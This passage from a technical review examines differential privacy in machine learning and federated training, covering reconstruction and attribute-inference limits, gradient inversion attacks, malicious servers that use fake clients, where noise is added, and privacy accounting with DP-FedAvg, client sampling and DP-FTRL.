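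On a larger sample of the same census data, raising ε from 0.1 to 10 improved the attacks by 5.7 to 11.4 points, depending on the generator. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed them by −0.9 to 3.4 points. Golob and colleagues explain that each generator can represent only some of the relationships between columns, so reducing the noise eventually reveals nothing more. They also cite earlier work, though, in which membership inference against two of these generators kept improving up to ε = 1,000.

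This evidence doesn't establish that ε = 10 is safe. Golob and colleagues stress that the plateau is something they measured, not something differential privacy guarantees. Even at ε = 2.2, for example, randomised response gives the true answer 90% of the time. The plateau also depends on these generators' limited capacity to store data. A neural network can store much more, and the diffusion model in the table memorised people when trained without noise.

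### Attributes that are easy to guess

An attacker who wants a single attribute often starts with a high chance of guessing it, and the limit on reconstruction then rules out very little. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) tested this in a revised version of their analysis, *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, using noisy counts from two public datasets, a US census survey and a log of calls to the San Francisco fire department. Each count covered three columns, such as the number of people who are aged 40, unemployed and unmarried.

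One experiment fitted a statistical model to each dataset and drew 100 artificial people from it, so the attacker's prior was known exactly. The attacker knew every column except one and tried to fill in the missing one for all 100 people. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, for most of the columns tested, the theory could not rule out at the 95% confidence level that the attacker would get at least 80 of the 100 right.

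For the column that records sex, guessing from the prior was right for 56% of people and the attack for 65%, while the theoretical limit was 84%. The prior accounts for most of that limit. Under the posterior formula, a prior of 56% can rise to at most 78% at ε = 1, and chance variation among 100 people plausibly explains the remaining six points. The noisy counts helped the attacker with only about nine people in 100. When the attacker had to recover more than five columns at once at ε = 3, the attack did no better than the prior.

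To separate real gains from lucky guesses, Swanberg and colleagues also report the attacker's advantage, (γ − κ)/(1 − κ). This is the share of the remaining uncertainty that the release removes. Ignoring δ, their bound on it simplifies to

advantage ≤ x/(1 + x), with x = κ(e^ε − 1).

They apply this measure to secrets in a language model's training text, and ask how small ε must be to keep the advantage below 5% for the easiest secret of each kind. The table lists the priors that the formula implies.

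| Secret | Prior of the likeliest value | ε needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random nine-digit number | one in a billion | 17.8 |
| Name in a company email | about 0.5% | 2.37 |
| Nine-digit password | about 18% | 0.25 |

At ε = 1, the limit on an attacker's advantage is 24% for the most common password and far below 5% for a typical one. At ε = 10, it is close to 100% for the most likely password and name, but negligible for a random number. A model can therefore pass an audit that uses planted random numbers and still offer no useful guarantee to people whose secrets are easiest to guess.

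These are upper limits, and Swanberg and colleagues also ran a real attack. They used DP-SGD to fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model, on 100 planted secrets, each with ten possible values. The attacker saw only the final model and combined its predictions with the prior. At ε = 10, this attacker did much worse than an ideal one who sees the noisy sum itself. The ideal attacker nearly matched the theoretical limit when all values were equally likely, but not when some were more common, so the limit is probably somewhat pessimistic for easily guessed secrets. Keeping a weak password out of the training text may be the better defence.

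### Text that appears in many people's records

Text can also leak because it appears in several people's records. Suppose 20 patients live in the same care home, and each patient's notes contain its address and the name of the nurse who runs it. A guarantee of ε = 0.5 for each patient's notes becomes ε = 10 for all 20 together. Leaving δ aside, a string that the model would produce once in a million attempts without their notes could appear in up to 2.2% of attempts with them. At ε = 1 per patient, the guarantee would set no useful limit.

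The nurse isn't a patient, so no unit of privacy in this dataset covers her. Our patient has a similar problem if her sister's notes mention her cancer as family history. Her guarantee limits the influence of the records she contributes, and information about her in other people's records counts as theirs. Similarly, Swanberg and colleagues note that their bounds assume different people's records are independent.

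A model may also produce a sensitive string for reasons unrelated to the private records. If a language model learned an address from public web pages before a hospital fine-tuned the model, noise added during fine-tuning won't remove the address.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, describe a system that hides membership but still reveals content. They fine-tuned 128 versions of GPT-2 on different selections of articles, with every article in exactly half of the selections. One version, chosen in secret, answers the user. At each word, the system compares the choices of all 128 versions and adds more noise where they disagree.

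To test the system, they forced every version whose selection included a certain article to produce a planted string. Without noise, the output revealed perfectly whether the secret version had memorised the string. At a strict privacy budget, the output revealed nothing measurable about this. The string still appeared about half the time, whether or not the secret version had memorised it, because half the versions voted for it and half for something else, and the noise made the result random.

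The system in this experiment satisfies PAC privacy, which limits how much the output reveals about which version is in use, so the experiment doesn't show that differential privacy would allow the same leak. Even when the secret version had not seen the article, 64 others had. If the article had been missing from the whole collection, no version would have voted for the string and the system would not have produced it. Producing the string half the time with the article and never without it would violate differential privacy at any finite ε with a small δ. The memorisation was also artificial. In a separate test, the planted string never became the model's first choice, even after 4,096 repetitions in the training data.

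### Releases that expose membership but not content

As with the hospital's exact count of smokers, a release can expose membership while revealing very little of any record. In *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction*, Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2025) describe an algorithm that exposes everyone's membership at once. Each of n people has a record of d random bits. The algorithm splits each record into pairs of bits and publishes only whether the two bits in each pair are equal.

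An attacker who already has someone's complete record can check whether it fits one of the published rows. With 1,000 people and 100 bits each, the chance that a random record fits any row is less than one in a trillion, so membership inference is almost perfect. But to an attacker who starts with no information about a person's record, each bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so they can't guess noticeably more than half of the bits correctly.

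Researchers have used fingerprinting attacks to prove that accurate solutions to some learning problems must memorise training data. Kaplan and colleagues argue that these attacks only detect membership. They construct algorithms that, under the same conditions, solve some of the problems and provably prevent the extraction of records. A project that only needs to prevent extraction may therefore need much less noise than the impossibility results suggest.

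Levi and Dagan's reconstruction result only seems to conflict with this, because their attacker designs the distribution that the data come from, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' attacker doesn't know it. Kaplan and colleagues show that knowing the distribution can determine whether an attack succeeds. In their example, an attacker with a list of candidates that includes the real records can pick out all the real ones, though they doubt that this counts as extraction.

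The assumption that attackers know little is hard to defend for medical data. Kaplan and colleagues say that their definition is not a definition of privacy and doesn't stop an attacker from learning sensitive bits. Suppose one of the published pairs records whether our patient smokes and whether she has HIV. An employer who knows enough of her record to find her row, and knows that she smokes, can learn her HIV status.

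## What the server sees in federated training, and where the noise is added

The limits on reconstruction in the earlier sections apply to an attacker who sees training results only after noise is added. In a federated consortium, the server may receive them before that. In the simplest arrangement, our bone-cancer patient's hospital sends the server its update exactly as computed, and a guarantee for the finished model doesn't cover that update. Her exposure to the server depends on how much of her scan the update contains and on who adds the noise.

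### Why an update can contain the record

The attack on linear regression in the section on large budgets worked because one record's gradient is a multiple of the record. The same holds for every generalized linear model, a family that includes logistic regression and predicts from a weighted sum of the values in a record. Write x for the record, y for its label, θ for the weights and ⟨θ, x⟩ for the weighted sum. The loss, which measures the prediction error, then has the form φ(⟨θ, x⟩, y). Raising one weight changes the sum in proportion to the value it multiplies, so the gradient is

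∇ℓ = c · x,

where c is a single number, the rate at which the loss changes with the sum. As Bhowmick and colleagues point out, anyone who sees this gradient sees the record itself, apart from its scale.

Suppose a hospital trains a linear model on one patient whose record is (2, 5, 1), and the prediction is 0.3 too high. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for the weights is 0.3 times the record, or (0.6, 1.5, 0.3). Most models also add a constant, called the bias, to the weighted sum, and the gradient for the bias is the error itself, 0.3. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns (2, 5, 1) exactly. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because it shrinks both gradients by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

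The same arithmetic works inside a neural network. Each neuron in a fully connected layer computes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs and adds a bias. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, derive what a server learns by dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient. For a single record, the answer is the input to that layer, and if the layer comes first in the network, its input is the record. For a batch of records, the answer is

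(Σ γₙhₙ) / (Σ γₙ),

where hₙ is the layer's input for record n and γₙ is the error signal that reaches the neuron from that record. If two scans have error signals of 0.3 and 0.1, the server gets a double exposure, three quarters of one scan and one quarter of the other.

This mixing protects patients only if several scans contribute to the same neuron's gradient. A ReLU, a common type of neuron, outputs zero whenever its sum is negative, and a scan that leaves it at zero adds nothing to its gradient. If only one scan in the batch activates a neuron, the server recovers that scan's input unmixed, however large the batch is.

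### Gradient inversion in deeper networks

Most image models have other layers before the first fully connected one, so division alone does not return the picture. The general form of gradient inversion is a search. The attacker looks for an input x′ that would have produced the observed gradient g, by minimising

‖∇ℓ(x′) − g‖² + a penalty for implausible images.

The attacker can often work out the labels separately from the gradient of the last layer.

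This search can go wrong because quite different images may produce nearly the same gradient. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, and often recovered the right patches in the wrong places. They used low-rank adaptation, a fine-tuning method in which clients train and share only a small part of the model, about 3.5 million numbers instead of 21 million in their largest setting. This gives the attacker less information. The researchers made up for some of the loss with an image generator trained on similar pictures and a small change to the model that the server sends out. The change added trainable parameters that encode each patch's position in every layer, and their gradients revealed where the patches belonged. It also slightly improved accuracy, so clients would have little reason to object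 to it.

Three ordinary features of federated training make the search harder:

- **Batch size.** With one image, Badiya and colleagues' attack reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.9 decibels on CIFAR-10, which means that a typical pixel was off by about 5% of the brightness range. With a batch of four it reached 21.0 decibels, or an error of about 9%. At 16 and 32 images, most of the advantage over the older attack disappeared.
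- **Local steps.** A client that takes several training steps before replying sends the total change, and each step started from a slightly different model. When each client held 16 images and took between two and eight steps, the same attack managed only 13.1 to 13.6 decibels, an error of more than 20%.
- **Averaging over clients.** If the server sees only a sum, ten clients with 32 records each look like one client with a batch of 320.

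None of these sets a limit that holds against a better attack, as a comparison by Gong and colleagues shows. Attacks in which the server only watches produced nothing recognisable at a batch size of 256 on any of five image datasets. In Gong and colleagues' own attack, a malicious server keeps the agreed architecture but chooses the model's parameters so that different records tend to activate different neurons, then reconstructs the pictures from the layer's inputs. On CIFAR-10 the attack reached over 90 decibels, a practically perfect copy, with batches of 32 and 64, and 37 decibels with a batch of 256.

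Secure aggregation has a similar weakness. It hides each client's update among the others, but the server still sees the exact sum. A server that sends each client a slightly different model can make their contributions land in separate parts of that sum. Gong and colleagues combined their attack with this earlier method and still reached about 52 decibels with ten clients and 640 records in a round. Clients could block this method by checking that they all received the same model.

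### Three places to add the noise

Adding noise makes it possible to prove a limit on privacy loss to anyone who sees the data only after the noise is added. The table compares three places to add the noise for a client-level guarantee, with noise multiplier σ, clipping norm C and M clients in the round.

| Placement | Who adds noise | What the server sees | What other clients and users of the model see | What the guarantee relies on |
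|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The server adds σC to the sum | Every raw update, or the raw sum under secure aggregation | A model with the full noise | An honest server |
| Local | Each client adds σC | Updates that are each private on their own | A model with more noise than it needs | The client's own software |
| Distributed | Each client adds σC/√(M − 1) | Only the noisy sum, thanks to secure aggregation | A model with about the full noise | Enough honest clients, and secure aggregation |

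Central differential privacy can protect our patient against an insurer who obtains the finished bone model, but not against someone who reads the raw updates on the server, such as its operator, an employee with access or a thief who breaks in.

Local noise closes this gap because the update is already private when it leaves the client. It also makes the model less accurate, since each client must add enough noise to hide its contribution on its own. A hospital that only wants to protect single records can lose less accuracy by running DP-SGD on its own data and sending the result, as the participants did in the local version of Naseri and colleagues' experiment. Each scan then has a record-level guarantee against the server, although the server may still learn a lot about the hospital's patients as a group.

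Bhowmick and colleagues proposed combining two layers of protection. They recommend a small ε on the shared model to protect against a powerful outsider who sees that model and may already know a great deal. They accept a large local ε against a curious onlooker, such as an employee who can read every update. The large local ε can't prevent membership inference, but it makes it hard to reconstruct an image that the onlooker knows little about. This division is sensible as long as the onlooker has neither a shortlist of patients nor a good generator of medical scans.

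Distributed noise is meant to match the accuracy of central noise without trusting the server with raw data. The variances of independent Gaussian noise add, so if M − 1 clients each contribute variance σ²C²/(M − 1), their total is σ²C², the same as a central server would add. With 100 clients and σ = C = 1, each client adds noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.1. The server must not see an update before the other clients' noise is added to it, so distributed noise needs secure aggregation.

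### When the other clients add nothing

The guarantee for distributed noise assumes that enough clients in a round are honest and add their share. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, point out that the server usually decides who takes part. A malicious server can therefore surround one real client with fake devices that it controls. It subtracts their known contributions from the sum and is left with the real client's update, protected only by the small share of noise that the client added itself. The attack works because the other clients in the round are not honest, and Boenisch and colleagues stress that the cryptography still works as designed.

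The size of the loss follows from the formula for the shares. If k clients add noise, the total variance is kσ²C²/(M − 1), and so

ρ = (M − 1) / (2kσ²).

The table starts from 100 clients and a noise level that gives ρ = 1.05, or ε = 8 by the standard conversion at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Clients who add noise | ρ for one round | ε | Highest accuracy of membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1.05 | 8 | 77% |
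| 50 | 2.1 | 12 | 85% |
| 10 | 10.4 | 32 | 99% |
| 1 (the target alone) | 104 | 173 | over 99.99% |

The guarantee weakens gradually as clients fail to add noise. If half of them fail, ε rises from 8 to 12, but a target with only its own noise has almost no protection against membership inference.

In one experiment, Boenisch and colleagues ran rounds of 50 participants with 20 CIFAR-10 images each and varied how many participants were real. When the target was the only real participant, 87% of its images came through unmixed with other images, according to their table (their text gives 95%). The figure was 40% with ten real participants, 25% with 20, and zero with 40. These figures count unmixed images, which were still noisy.

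Their main demonstrations used weak noise, with σ = 0.1 and 100 clients, which gives a ρ of at least 50 per round even if everyone is honest. For a picture with 3,072 values, the correlation limit from the section on large budgets is 18% when all the clients add their noise and 87% when only the target does. The experiments clearly show how much protection is lost when the other clients' noise is missing, but not that the attack succeeds against a well-chosen budget.

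A stronger privacy setting might fail too, because the target's own share of the noise shrinks as the number of clients grows. With σ = 1, which gives ρ = 0.5 in an honest round, a target who is the only real client among 100 supposed ones has μ = √99, or about 10. Schwethelm and colleagues' diffusion attack recovered general features of a picture at that μ. With 1,000 supposed clients, μ is about 32, and at that level the attack produced close copies. Their attacker worked from one picture at a time, so an update computed from many pictures would be harder to invert. Large rounds of anonymous phones are therefore the most exposed to this attack.

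A consortium of four hospitals is in a better position because the hospitals know each other, so a server can't easily invent one. Even if the other three added no noise, ρ would only triple, from 1.05 to 3.15, and ε would rise from 8 to about 15.

Boenisch and colleagues argue that the threat is realistic for large services. They point out that Google researchers placed 189 of their own devices in the live training of the company's phone keyboard for a research project. They also note that two or three employees can often approve a change to a company's code, so a few insiders could mount the attack in occasional rounds while the rest of the training looked normal.

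In the attack that sends different models to different clients, the clients are real, and each still adds its share of the distributed noise even if the model it received makes its update zero.

### Proposed remedies

Boenisch and colleagues explain why several obvious defenses don't help against a server that controls fake clients. Clients could demand a cryptographic proof that every other client computed its update correctly and added the right noise, but the server knows the fake clients' noise and can subtract it even when they follow the protocol. Homomorphic encryption lets a server add up numbers it can't read, but it fails in the designs the researchers consider because the clients, including the fake ones, decrypt the sum. A registry of verified devices doesn't help if the server can register its own.

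Some remedies take decisions away from the server:

- **Let clients choose when to take part.** If each device decides at random whether to join a round, the server can't assemble a round around one target. This makes the system more complicated to run, and a large enough population of fakes would still be dangerous.
- **Choose clients by reputation.** A system called Biscotti selects participants by their past behaviour, which it records on a blockchain. Boenisch and colleagues object that a fake could send good updates and still neglect its other duties, such as adding noise.
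- **Publish the model or use secure hardware.** Either would make it harder for a server to tamper with the model it sends out. Secure hardware has weaknesses of its own, however, and even an untampered model can leak records.

Fixing the cause requires a joint protocol in which the clients and server generate the full noise together and add it before anyone sees the sum. In 2023, Boenisch and colleagues knew of no such protocol for gradients, and expected one to require too much communication to be practical for models with many parameters. They concluded that people should join only if they trust the server or add the full noise themselves. Most phone users can do neither, because the company that runs the server usually also writes the software on the phone.

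### Why a noise level is not a budget

Experiments on gradient inversion often describe the defence only by the standard deviation of the noise, as Meng and colleagues did, but the privacy budget also depends on the clipping norm.

Suppose a client adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number in its update. If it first clips the update to a length of 0.1, the noise multiplier is 1 and ρ is 0.5. If it clips to a length of 4, the multiplier is 0.025 and ρ is 800. If it doesn't clip, one unusual record could move the update any distance, so no finite privacy budget holds.

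Clipping an update after adding noise can't repair a missing privacy guarantee, because it only processes the noisy result. The scale of the noise must not depend on the private data, or the noise itself can reveal information about that data.

The calculation must also include the number of rounds. At ρ = 0.5 per round, a client that takes part in 200 rounds has a total ρ of 100. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is 5.3 for one round and 168 for all 200. An ε is therefore nearly as hard to interpret as a bare noise level if it is unclear whether it covers one round or the whole run.

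### Inversion under noise in 2026

Four studies from 2026 tested gradient inversion against noise or clipping, but none reports an ε that clearly covers a whole training run.

Only Gong and colleagues give an ε for the noise they tested against their own attack. They used Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, on batches of 32 ImageNet images. At ε = 10 the reconstructions reached about 20 decibels, so a typical pixel was off by about a tenth of the brightness range. Stronger noise reduced the model's accuracy considerably. They don't report a clipping norm or a total ε over all rounds.

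The privacy budget for a whole record in this reconstruction was almost certainly larger than the stated ε = 10, which is a fairly ordinary value. If ε = 10 covered everything a record contributes to the update, then by the bound from Bayes' rule the update could raise the attacker's chance by a factor of at most about 22,000, or about 500 million if ε has to be doubled to cover replacing a record. The attack uses no trained image generator, only the fact that natural images compress well, so its chance of guessing a particular photograph this closely beforehand was far smaller than one in 500 million, and success would still have been unlikely. The stated ε probably applies to each parameter separately, as it did in Hitaj and colleagues' experiments, which would make the budget for a whole record enormously larger.

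Badiya and colleagues report noise levels but no privacy budget. They scored their attack by structural similarity, where 1 means identical images. It scored 0.79 without a defence and 0.77 when clients clipped gradients to a length of 4.0, so clipping alone barely helped. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered the score to 0.31, and noise of 0.1 lowered it to 0.03. They also tried both defences together, but added the noise before clipping, so the combination has no finite privacy budget.

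If they had clipped to 4.0 first, noise of 0.1 would have given a ρ of 800 for a single step. An attack can fail even at such a loose budget because, with about 3.5 million shared parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 190, while the clipped gradient has a length of at most 4. The noisy gradient therefore gives very little guidance to a search for an image whose gradient points the same way. But μ is 40, so an attacker with a shortlist of candidate images would almost never pick the wrong one. The score of 0.03 shows that this noise stops this particular search, and it isn't evidence that a ρ of 800 is safe.

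The other two studies propose their own defences and use differential privacy as a comparison. In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026), three clients trained an image classifier with a batch size of 16. The defence, NODE, adds noise only perpendicular to the true gradient and scales it to the gradient's length, which keeps the angle between the true and noisy gradients constant. The table shows accuracy and the structural similarity achieved by CI-Net, the strongest of five attacks in most of the paper's tests.

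| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 similarity | Chest X-ray accuracy | Chest X-ray similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.99 | 91.2% | 0.95 |
| DP-SGD, σ = 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.94 | 85.2% | 0.80 |
| DP-SGD, σ = 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.29 | 85.0% | 0.18 |
| Pruning (drops the smallest gradient values) | 89.7% | 0.85 | 86.1% | 0.36 |
| NODE, cosine 0.2 | 90.3% | 0.24 | 89.8% | 0.29 |
| NODE, cosine 0.1 | 89.3% | 0.08 | 89.3% | 0.06 |

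NODE does better than DP-SGD here on both accuracy and similarity, but Ren and Zhang give no ε for DP-SGD. If σ is the noise multiplier, as in their theory, even σ = 0.004 means a ρ of about 31,000 per step, so they are comparing NODE with a version of DP-SGD that has almost no formal privacy.

Ren and Zhang also claim a theorem that NODE has the same differential privacy budget as DP-SGD, provided that no record's gradient is much longer than the average gradient. This can't be right, because the server can calculate the exact length of the true gradient g. The noise is perpendicular to g and has length ‖g‖·tan θ, where θ is the fixed angle, so the noisy gradient always has length ‖g‖/cos θ, and the server knows θ. If our patient's record changes ‖g‖ at all, an attacker who knows the other records can tell with certainty whether she was included, and no finite ε with a small δ allows that.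 NODE may well help against inversion, but it doesn't provide differential privacy.

As with membership inference, a weak attack can make a defence look better than it is. The CI-Net attack still reached a similarity of 0.85 on CIFAR-10 after pruning, but the same pruning reduced IG, an older attack from 2020, to 0.04.

That is a concern for Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), who tested their defence only against IG in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*. In their system, HyperFL++, clients share only a hypernetwork, which generates part of each client's model, and keep the final layer and an input vector private. On CIFAR-10, IG reached 16.2 decibels against ordinary federated training, 8.3 against HyperFL++ and between 7.9 and 9.8 against three differentially private methods. Guo and colleagues argue that inversion is infeasible because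 the server lacks the private parts, but their argument covers only a server that follows the protocol and attacks by matching gradients. They give no ε for HyperFL++, and the shared parameters still depend on the patients' records, so a different attack might recover more from them.

The three private methods were much less accurate than ordinary federated training. With 20 clients on CIFAR-10, they reached between 29% and 52%, compared with 70%. HyperFL++ did better than ordinary training in most of the tests. Guo and colleagues adapted the private methods to add the noise before the server sees anything, and they set ε = 4. Their main text doesn't make clear whether that covers one round or all 200. If it covers the whole run, the methods lost this much accuracy under a moderate privacy budget. If it covers one round, and every client takes part in every round, the total ε at δ = 10⁻⁵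 is about 112.

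## How noise, clients and rounds fix the budget and the model's error

The privacy budget for a whole training run depends on the noise multiplier σ, the number of rounds T and the rule for choosing which clients take part. The number of clients per round, M, then determines how much the noise disturbs the model.

### One private round, line by line

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, designed the standard algorithm, DP-FedAvg, with next-word prediction on phone keyboards in mind. Its guarantee is client-level, so it covers everything that one user has typed. With a trusted server, a round goes like this:

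1. The server selects each of the N users with probability q, independently of the others. On average, M = qN users take part.
2. Each selected phone downloads the model, trains it on its own text and computes the update Δᵢ.
3. The phone shortens Δᵢ to length C if it is longer.
4. The server adds up the clipped updates.
5. The server adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each of the d coordinates of the sum.
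6. The server divides the result by M and adds it to the model.

The phone can take any number of training steps in step 2 without weakening privacy, because step 3 limits the size of the whole update. This favours long local training, since fewer rounds use less of the privacy budget.

Step 6 divides by the expected number of users, and the server must not replace this with the number who took part. That number depends on whether a particular user was there, so one person could change both the sum and the divisor. McMahan and colleagues prove that such a divisor can double a user's influence, even when it has a lower limit. In their tests, training worked just as well with the fixed divisor.

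### From the noise to the budget

Suppose first that every client takes part in every round. Each round then costs 1/(2σ²), and the costs add up:

ρ = T/(2σ²).

Four times as many rounds therefore need twice the noise to stay within the same budget.

To turn ρ into an (ε, δ) pair, recall that each output multiplies an attacker's odds by some factor, whose logarithm is normally distributed with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) shows that this logarithm exceeds ε with probability at most exp(−(ε − ρ)²/(4ρ)). Setting the bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the standard conversion, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). An engineer with a target ε can also run the calculation backwards:

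ρ = (√(ln(1/δ) + ε) − √ln(1/δ))², and then σ = √(T/(2ρ)).

With 500 rounds and ρ = 1, σ is 15.8 and ε is 7.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Adding the ε's of the 500 rounds instead would give 153, with a total δ of 0.005.

### What random sampling saves

If the server picks clients at random, a given client is absent from most rounds and loses no privacy in them. The observer also can't tell which rounds the client joined, which reduces the privacy loss further.

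The size of the saving follows from the ratio that Hayes and colleagues' simulation used. In one round, the output w is 1 − q + q·r times as probable with the client as without, where r = exp((2w − 1)/(2σ²)). Without the client, r averages 1 and r² averages e^(1/σ²). The square of the whole ratio therefore averages

1 + q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1),

and its logarithm is the Rényi divergence of order 2. At σ = 1, it is 1 if the client always takes part and 0.00017 if q is 1%. Sampling has cut the cost of the round almost 6,000-fold. For small q and fairly large σ, the cost falls with q², so an engineer who wants to keep the cost fixed can reduce the noise roughly in proportion to q.

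The saving from sampling disappears at very high orders. These orders give more weight to rare outputs that all but prove that the client took part, and sampling can't hide a client after such an output. Since ρ has to hold at every order, sampling doesn't lower ρ at all. It does lower ε at a given δ. Engineers compute this ε by tracking the divergence at many moderate orders and keeping the smallest ε that results. *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (2019) analyses this combination of sampling and noise.

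McMahan and colleagues computed ε for several sizes of project, with δ slightly smaller than one divided by the number of users:

| Users | Users per round | σ | ε after 1 round | ε after 1,000 | ε after 10,000 | ε after 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 7.50 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.39 | 8.13 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 1.95 |
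| 1 million | 10,000 | 1 | 1.73 | 3.06 | 8.49 | 187 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

In the second row, ε is 1.39 after 10,000 rounds. If all million users took part in every round with the same σ, ε would be about 5,550.

### Why sampling is hard on real devices

These figures assume that the server draws a fresh random sample from the whole population in every round. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021), in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, point out that a federated server has little control over which clients are available, and that the available population varies widely from moment to moment. A server that takes whichever phones are online can't claim the stronger privacy guarantee that random sampling provides.

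The discount also applies only to observers who don't know which clients took part. A server that sends the model to the selected phones knows this, so our client's privacy loss to that server isn't discounted in the rounds it joins.

Clients could do the sampling themselves. In *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning* (2022), each available client decides at random whether to join a round, then trains on a random part of its data. The client can track its own privacy loss without knowing how many others joined. *Privacy Amplification via Random Check-Ins*, by Balle, Kairouz and colleagues, is also motivated by the difficulty of sampling uniformly across distributed devices. Kairouz and colleagues object that clients in such schemes may still have to track how many rounds the server has completed while they are available.

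A simpler approach is to limit how often each client takes part. If nobody joins more than k rounds, the budget is

ρ = k/(2σ²),

whatever the order of the clients and even if the attacker knows it. With 500,000 phones, 1,000 per round and 500 rounds, each phone needs to join only once. At ρ = 1, σ is then 0.71 instead of 15.8. The cap has to hold for the busiest client, and this takes some care. Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks*, warn that when messages arrive late, fast clients may take part much more often than slow ones and so face a greater privacy risk.

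Kairouz and colleagues go further with DP-FTRL, an algorithm that needs no random sampling and correlates its noise across rounds. The model after t rounds is the starting model plus the sum of t updates, and if each update gets independent noise, the error in this sum keeps growing. DP-FTRL instead adds noise to a tree of partial sums, which cover single rounds, pairs of rounds, groups of four and so on.

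If training runs for 512 rounds and each client joins once, every update enters ten partial sums, so each partial sum needs ten times the noise variance of a single independent round. But the server can compute the total after any round by adding at most nine partial sums, so the variance of the noise in the total is at most 90 times that of a single independent round. With independent noise in every round, it would reach 511 times by round 511.

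Privacy accounting is easy to get wrong when clients participate more than once. Kairouz and colleagues corrected their published paper, which had overlooked that a client who joins several times can contribute more than once to the same partial sum. After the correction, DP-FTRL needed a larger ε than first reported to outperform DP-SGD with sampling in long training runs.

Google trains its keyboard models this way because the method doesn't require sampling phones uniformly (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*). Later methods choose the correlations more cleverly, so that the noise in one round cancels part of the noise from earlier rounds. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) is a book-length introduction to these methods, and *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) notes that they substantially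 improve on DP-SGD in federated training without sampling.

None of this helps four hospitals that all take part in every round. But under record-level privacy, each hospital can draw random batches from its own database, which is much easier than sampling phones.

### How large the noise is beside the update

A budget is useful only if the model can still learn. Each clipped update has length at most C, so their average does too. The noise vector has d independent coordinates with standard deviation σC/M, so its length is about σC√d/M. Dividing the noise by the largest possible average update cancels C and leaves σ√d/M. With full participation, σ is √(T/(2ρ)), and so

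noise-to-update ratio = (√d/M) · √(T/(2ρ)).

For a model with a million parameters trained for 500 rounds with C = 1 and ρ = 1, √d is 1,000 and √(T/(2ρ)) is 15.8.

- With 1,000 clients per round, the ratio is about 15.8 at ρ = 1 and 1.6 at ρ = 100.
- With 100,000 clients, it is about 0.16 at ρ = 1.
- With four hospitals and client-level privacy, it is about 4,000 at ρ = 1.

The noise and the update have equal length when the budget is dT/(2M²), which is 0.025 for 100,000 clients, 250 for 1,000 clients and almost 16 million for four hospitals. A small consortium therefore can't hide whole hospitals and still train a model of this size. Even 1,000 clients are under pressure to choose a budget too large to prevent membership inference. At such a budget, protection against reconstruction depends on the effective dimension of the data.

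For record-level privacy, M is instead the number of records per round. If each of the four hospitals trains on 10,000 records in every round and a single noise draw covers them all, the ratio is about 0.4 at ρ = 1. The seed-colour exercise had only a few dozen records per client, far too few to reach that ratio.

The ratio is optimistic because it assumes the average update has length C, which happens only if every client's update reaches the clipping norm and they all point the same way. Real clients' updates point in different directions, so the true average is shorter and the noise is larger relative to it.

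It is pessimistic in another respect, because noise partly averages out over rounds. If the updates keep pointing the same way, the total movement after T rounds grows in proportion to T, while the total noise grows only in proportion to √T. The ratio of the two totals is

√d/(M√(2ρ)),

which doesn't depend on T. For 1,000 clients at ρ = 1, it is 0.71, although the noise in each single round is almost 16 times as long as the update. A ratio above 1 therefore slows learning but doesn't rule it out.

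McMahan and colleagues' experiments on a model with 1.35 million parameters agree with this. With updates clipped to a length of 20, noise of 0.024 per coordinate, which makes a vector of length 28, barely slowed the early rounds but did more harm later, when the remaining improvements were small. Noise of 0.2 per coordinate, which σ = 1 requires with 100 users per round, makes a vector about 12 times the clipping length and destroyed the model's accuracy. With 5,000 users per round, σ = 1 makes a noise vector 0.23 times the clipping length, and the model lost almost no accuracy.

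The last result is partly an extrapolation. Training with 5,000 users per round took too much computation, so McMahan and colleagues trained with 100 users and only as much noise as 5,000 would have needed. They checked this shortcut with 1,250 users, and the two accuracy curves were almost identical. If a project can find more clients, adding them lowers the noise but requires more computation.

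### The floor under the error

Averaging can't remove the noise completely, because a fixed privacy budget requires more noise per round as the number of rounds grows.

Let F be the model's average loss over all clients, and let F₀ be the distance between its starting value and its lowest possible value. Assume that F is smooth, meaning that its gradient ∇F changes by at most L times the distance moved. In each round, the server takes a step of size λ along the noisy gradient ∇F + ξ, where the noise ξ has an average squared length of dσ²C²/M². Smoothness then guarantees that

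F(new) ≤ F(old) − λ⟨∇F, ∇F + ξ⟩ + (Lλ²/2)·‖∇F + ξ‖².

The rest takes four steps:

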